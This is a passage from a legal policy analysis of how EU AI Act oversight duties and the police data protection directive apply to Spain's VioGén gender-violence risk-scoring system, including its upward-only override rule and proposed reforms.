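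### Whether officers may refuse a score

Overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it. VioGén's protocol allows very little of this. Officers must use the official forms in every case, and they may raise the risk level the system assigns but not lower it.

The upward-only rule conflicts with a literal reading of the Act, because an officer who thinks a "high" is mistaken cannot disregard or reverse it. However, Article 14 requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Wrongly lowering a grade may expose a woman to an attack, while wrongly raising it mostly wastes patrol time. The ministry could therefore argue that the rule serves that purpose better than letting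 officers change grades in either direction.

The rule is also less rigid than it looks. Officers can correct a wrong answer on the form, which may lower the level. The protocol also lets the police make a case inactive at any risk level if something, such as the man's imprisonment, makes another attack impossible. These two options cover the clearest reasons for ignoring a high score. They don't cover an officer who has accurate answers and still thinks the result is too high, perhaps because the man has moved to the other end of Spain and started a new life there.

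Such errors can still put a man under police surveillance for no good reason and leave officers with less time for other women. The ministry counted 17,074 active cases above low risk on 30 November 2026. If one in twenty was rated that high because of an error that an experienced officer would recognise, police would be spending patrol hours unnecessarily on about 850 cases.

The upward-only rule seems a sound safeguard when it limits the officer who fills in the form, but a ban on *anyone* lowering a level is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 14 gives the power to override to the people in charge of oversight, who need not be the officers taking the complaint. The ministry could resolve the difficulty by letting a specialised supervisor lower a level after speaking to the woman and recording specific reasons, with a second person's agreement. The two English forces developing DARAT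 planned something similar for their supervisors.

The power to stop the system matters most if the software fails. In Allegheny County, a fault gave child protection staff wrong scores. A Spanish officer who suspected a similar fault would still need a risk level in the system before the woman left the station. The ministry could meet the duty by naming someone who can suspend the scoring and by requiring medium-level protection for every woman until it works again.

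### What police forces must provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Differences between forces may matter most in training. The 2025 instruction requires the ministry to arrange training with the National Police and the Guardia Civil within their own programmes, but the clause does not mention the 862 local forces that also have access to VioGén. Local officers need clearance and training to use the system, but it is unclear who must teach them to assess risk.

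Officers have formal authority to raise a risk level, but not to assign the staff that a higher level requires. Even with good training, an officer responsible for more than 100 women hardly has the "necessary support" the Act requires. Officers must record these staff shortages, and the records could show how often shortages hindered protection and whether officers at the most understaffed stations raise fewer scores.

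Deployers who control a system's input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty gets less attention than the power to override, but it fits the known failures better. In the Madrid follow-up study, more than half of the forms relied on the woman's account alone. In Stefany González Escarramán's case, the court criticised the officers for failing to make inquiries. A police force could comply fully with the override rules and still produce low scores from poor information.

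Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The assessment has to describe how human oversight will work. For VioGén, a serious description would have to include how much time officers have for each case and what happens when they disagree with a score.

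### The data protection route

The Law Enforcement Directive, an EU law from 2016, governs how the police use personal data. It applies whether or not VioGén is an AI system, and the Digital Omnibus does not change it. Article 11 prohibits decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may authorise such decisions by law, but must then provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Spain's 2021 law implementing the directive allows such decisions only if a statute or EU law expressly authorises them.

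A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakens the ministry's obvious answer that an officer makes every VioGén decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no recourse, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision.

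The ruling interpreted the EU's general data protection regulation, not the police directive, but the two prohibitions have similar wording. A woman graded low risk could argue that officers draw strongly on the score and that it significantly affects her, since it determines whether patrols pass her home. In *SCHUFA*, the German court found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The 95 per cent figure looks like similar evidence for VioGén.

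The comparison is limited because the bank received a finished score from another company, while a Spanish officer interviews the woman, judges each answer and may raise the result. The decision was not solely automated if the officer telephoned the neighbours before agreeing with the score, but it might have been if the officer only typed in the woman's answers and clicked "accept". A court would have to look at what happened in her case, because an old average for all officers cannot show it.

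The parallel is closer when a judge relies on the police grade, because the judge, like the bank, receives a category from another body and cannot see how the formula produced it. The judge who refused González Escarramán a restraining order cited the VioGén result, but also had other evidence.

The man she reported may have the stronger argument. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The protocol lets officers raise a score they think is too low but not lower one they think is too high. A man whose movements the police watch because of a "high" score could therefore claim that nobody had the power to reconsider it. The ministry would reply that officers chose the answers and can correct them, and that only a judge can impose a tracking device. No court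 seems to have decided the point.

If a court applied *SCHUFA* to VioGén, the ministry would need a statute that expressly authorised automated grading. The protocol is only an instruction from a secretary of state. Both the woman and the man would gain the right to have a person reconsider the grade, which could help her obtain more protection and him less surveillance. Neither would necessarily learn how the formula worked, because the police directive's right of access, unlike the general regulation's, does not include meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

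### Can oversight duties work?

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, thinks that rules like Article 14 may do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they require people to detect and correct an algorithm's errors, which people generally cannot do. In his view, the policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge, who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

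VioGén's protocol illustrates the second part of Green's argument well. The ministry designed the formula and keeps its weights secret, yet the protocol makes each grade the officer's decision. The first part of the argument is too sweeping. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, and social workers in Colorado seem to have used a score well without following it. But staff in both places could see relevant facts that the score left out. Green's pessimism is more convincing where an officer has only the answers the formula has already used.

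Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. For VioGén, this would mean testing whether officers notice a wrong score before relying on them to do so. The Act's fundamental rights assessment comes close, but it requires a description of the oversight rather than evidence that it works.

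*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) makes a narrower criticism. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Its causes also include workload and working conditions, which deployers control, while Article 14 puts the duty on providers. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an inspector can check whether a training course mentioned automation bias but cannot easily tell whether the bias affected an officer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on current research into how people use AI and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

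The division between providers and deployers is less of a problem in Spain, where the ministry designs the tool and runs the two national forces, so it could change the screen and the staffing together. The criticism applies in full to a town council's police force, which controls the staffing but not the software.

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept that it often fails, and try to specify when it can succeed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs four things: enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A VioGén officer has only half the necessary power, because they can raise the risk level but not lower it, and they often have too little information. Exhaustion at the end of a shift threatens their self-control, and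 fear of blame may affect their intentions. A ministry could address most of these problems.

In an earlier paper, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Overseers should, among other things, justify their decisions, share them with others and answer for them. This would suit VioGén better than relying on each officer's vigilance. It also answers much of Green's objection, provided that someone checks the formula as well as the officers. If no one checks the formula, having more people approve a bad score would only make it look more trustworthy.

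### Measures that would give the duties some content

Officers could enter a provisional grade after completing the form, before VioGén displays its own. This would help meet the Act's duty to keep officers aware of automation bias, because they would see each time their grade differed from the system's. Only the ministry can add this step to VioGén, so it falls under the provider's obligations. Its effect when the score is wrong is largely untested, so the ministry should compare these officers' final grades with those of officers who saw the score first.

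The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep these logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for VioGén, because the ministry's follow-up studies last about a year and some killings happen later. The log should keep every version of the form, the risk level before and after any change, and a short reason for accepting or raising it. Officers could pick the reason from a list, with options such as "neighbour interviewed, nothing new". This would take seconds and give a reviewer more information than a pasted paragraph. The police directive already requires automated systems to log changes to personal data, so part of this record should exist.

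Providers must state a high-risk system's accuracy in the instructions they give to deployers, which supports the requirement that overseers be able to understand the system's limits. They don't have to tell the public, and police systems are registered in a restricted part of the EU's database. The ministry could still publish, every year, how often officers raised each risk level and how many women at each level reported new violence. It would have to combine the high and extreme levels, because only 22 women were at extreme risk and some could be identifiable. It should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because officers could meet it by raising scores at random.

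An officer cannot understand a tool's limitations without learning when it was wrong. Deployers must also monitor how a system performs. After a killing or an attempted killing, the protocol already requires a specialised central unit to add a full report to VioGén, but it does not specify that the officer who graded the case should receive it. Officers would learn very little from deaths alone, because they are so rare. If about 3 in 10,000 women are killed, an officer who assesses 50 new cases a year would see one such death in about 67 years. New violence is much more common, and at the rates the ministry seems to have found for the two lowest levels of the 2019 form, 8.3 and 13.7 per cent, the same officer would learn of between four and seven new reports from each year's cases. Officers should also see the cases that ended well, because feedback on failures alone would teach them to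 raise every score.

The Act does not require an independent audit of a tool like VioGén. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment before use, so the ministry would certify its own system. A supervisory authority could inspect it later. The ministry could also commission an external audit voluntarily, as the Catalan government did for its prison tool, RisCanvi, publishing the results in 2024. The auditors would need the current weights, the logs and reliable data on repeat violence, which the ministry did not give the Valencia team.
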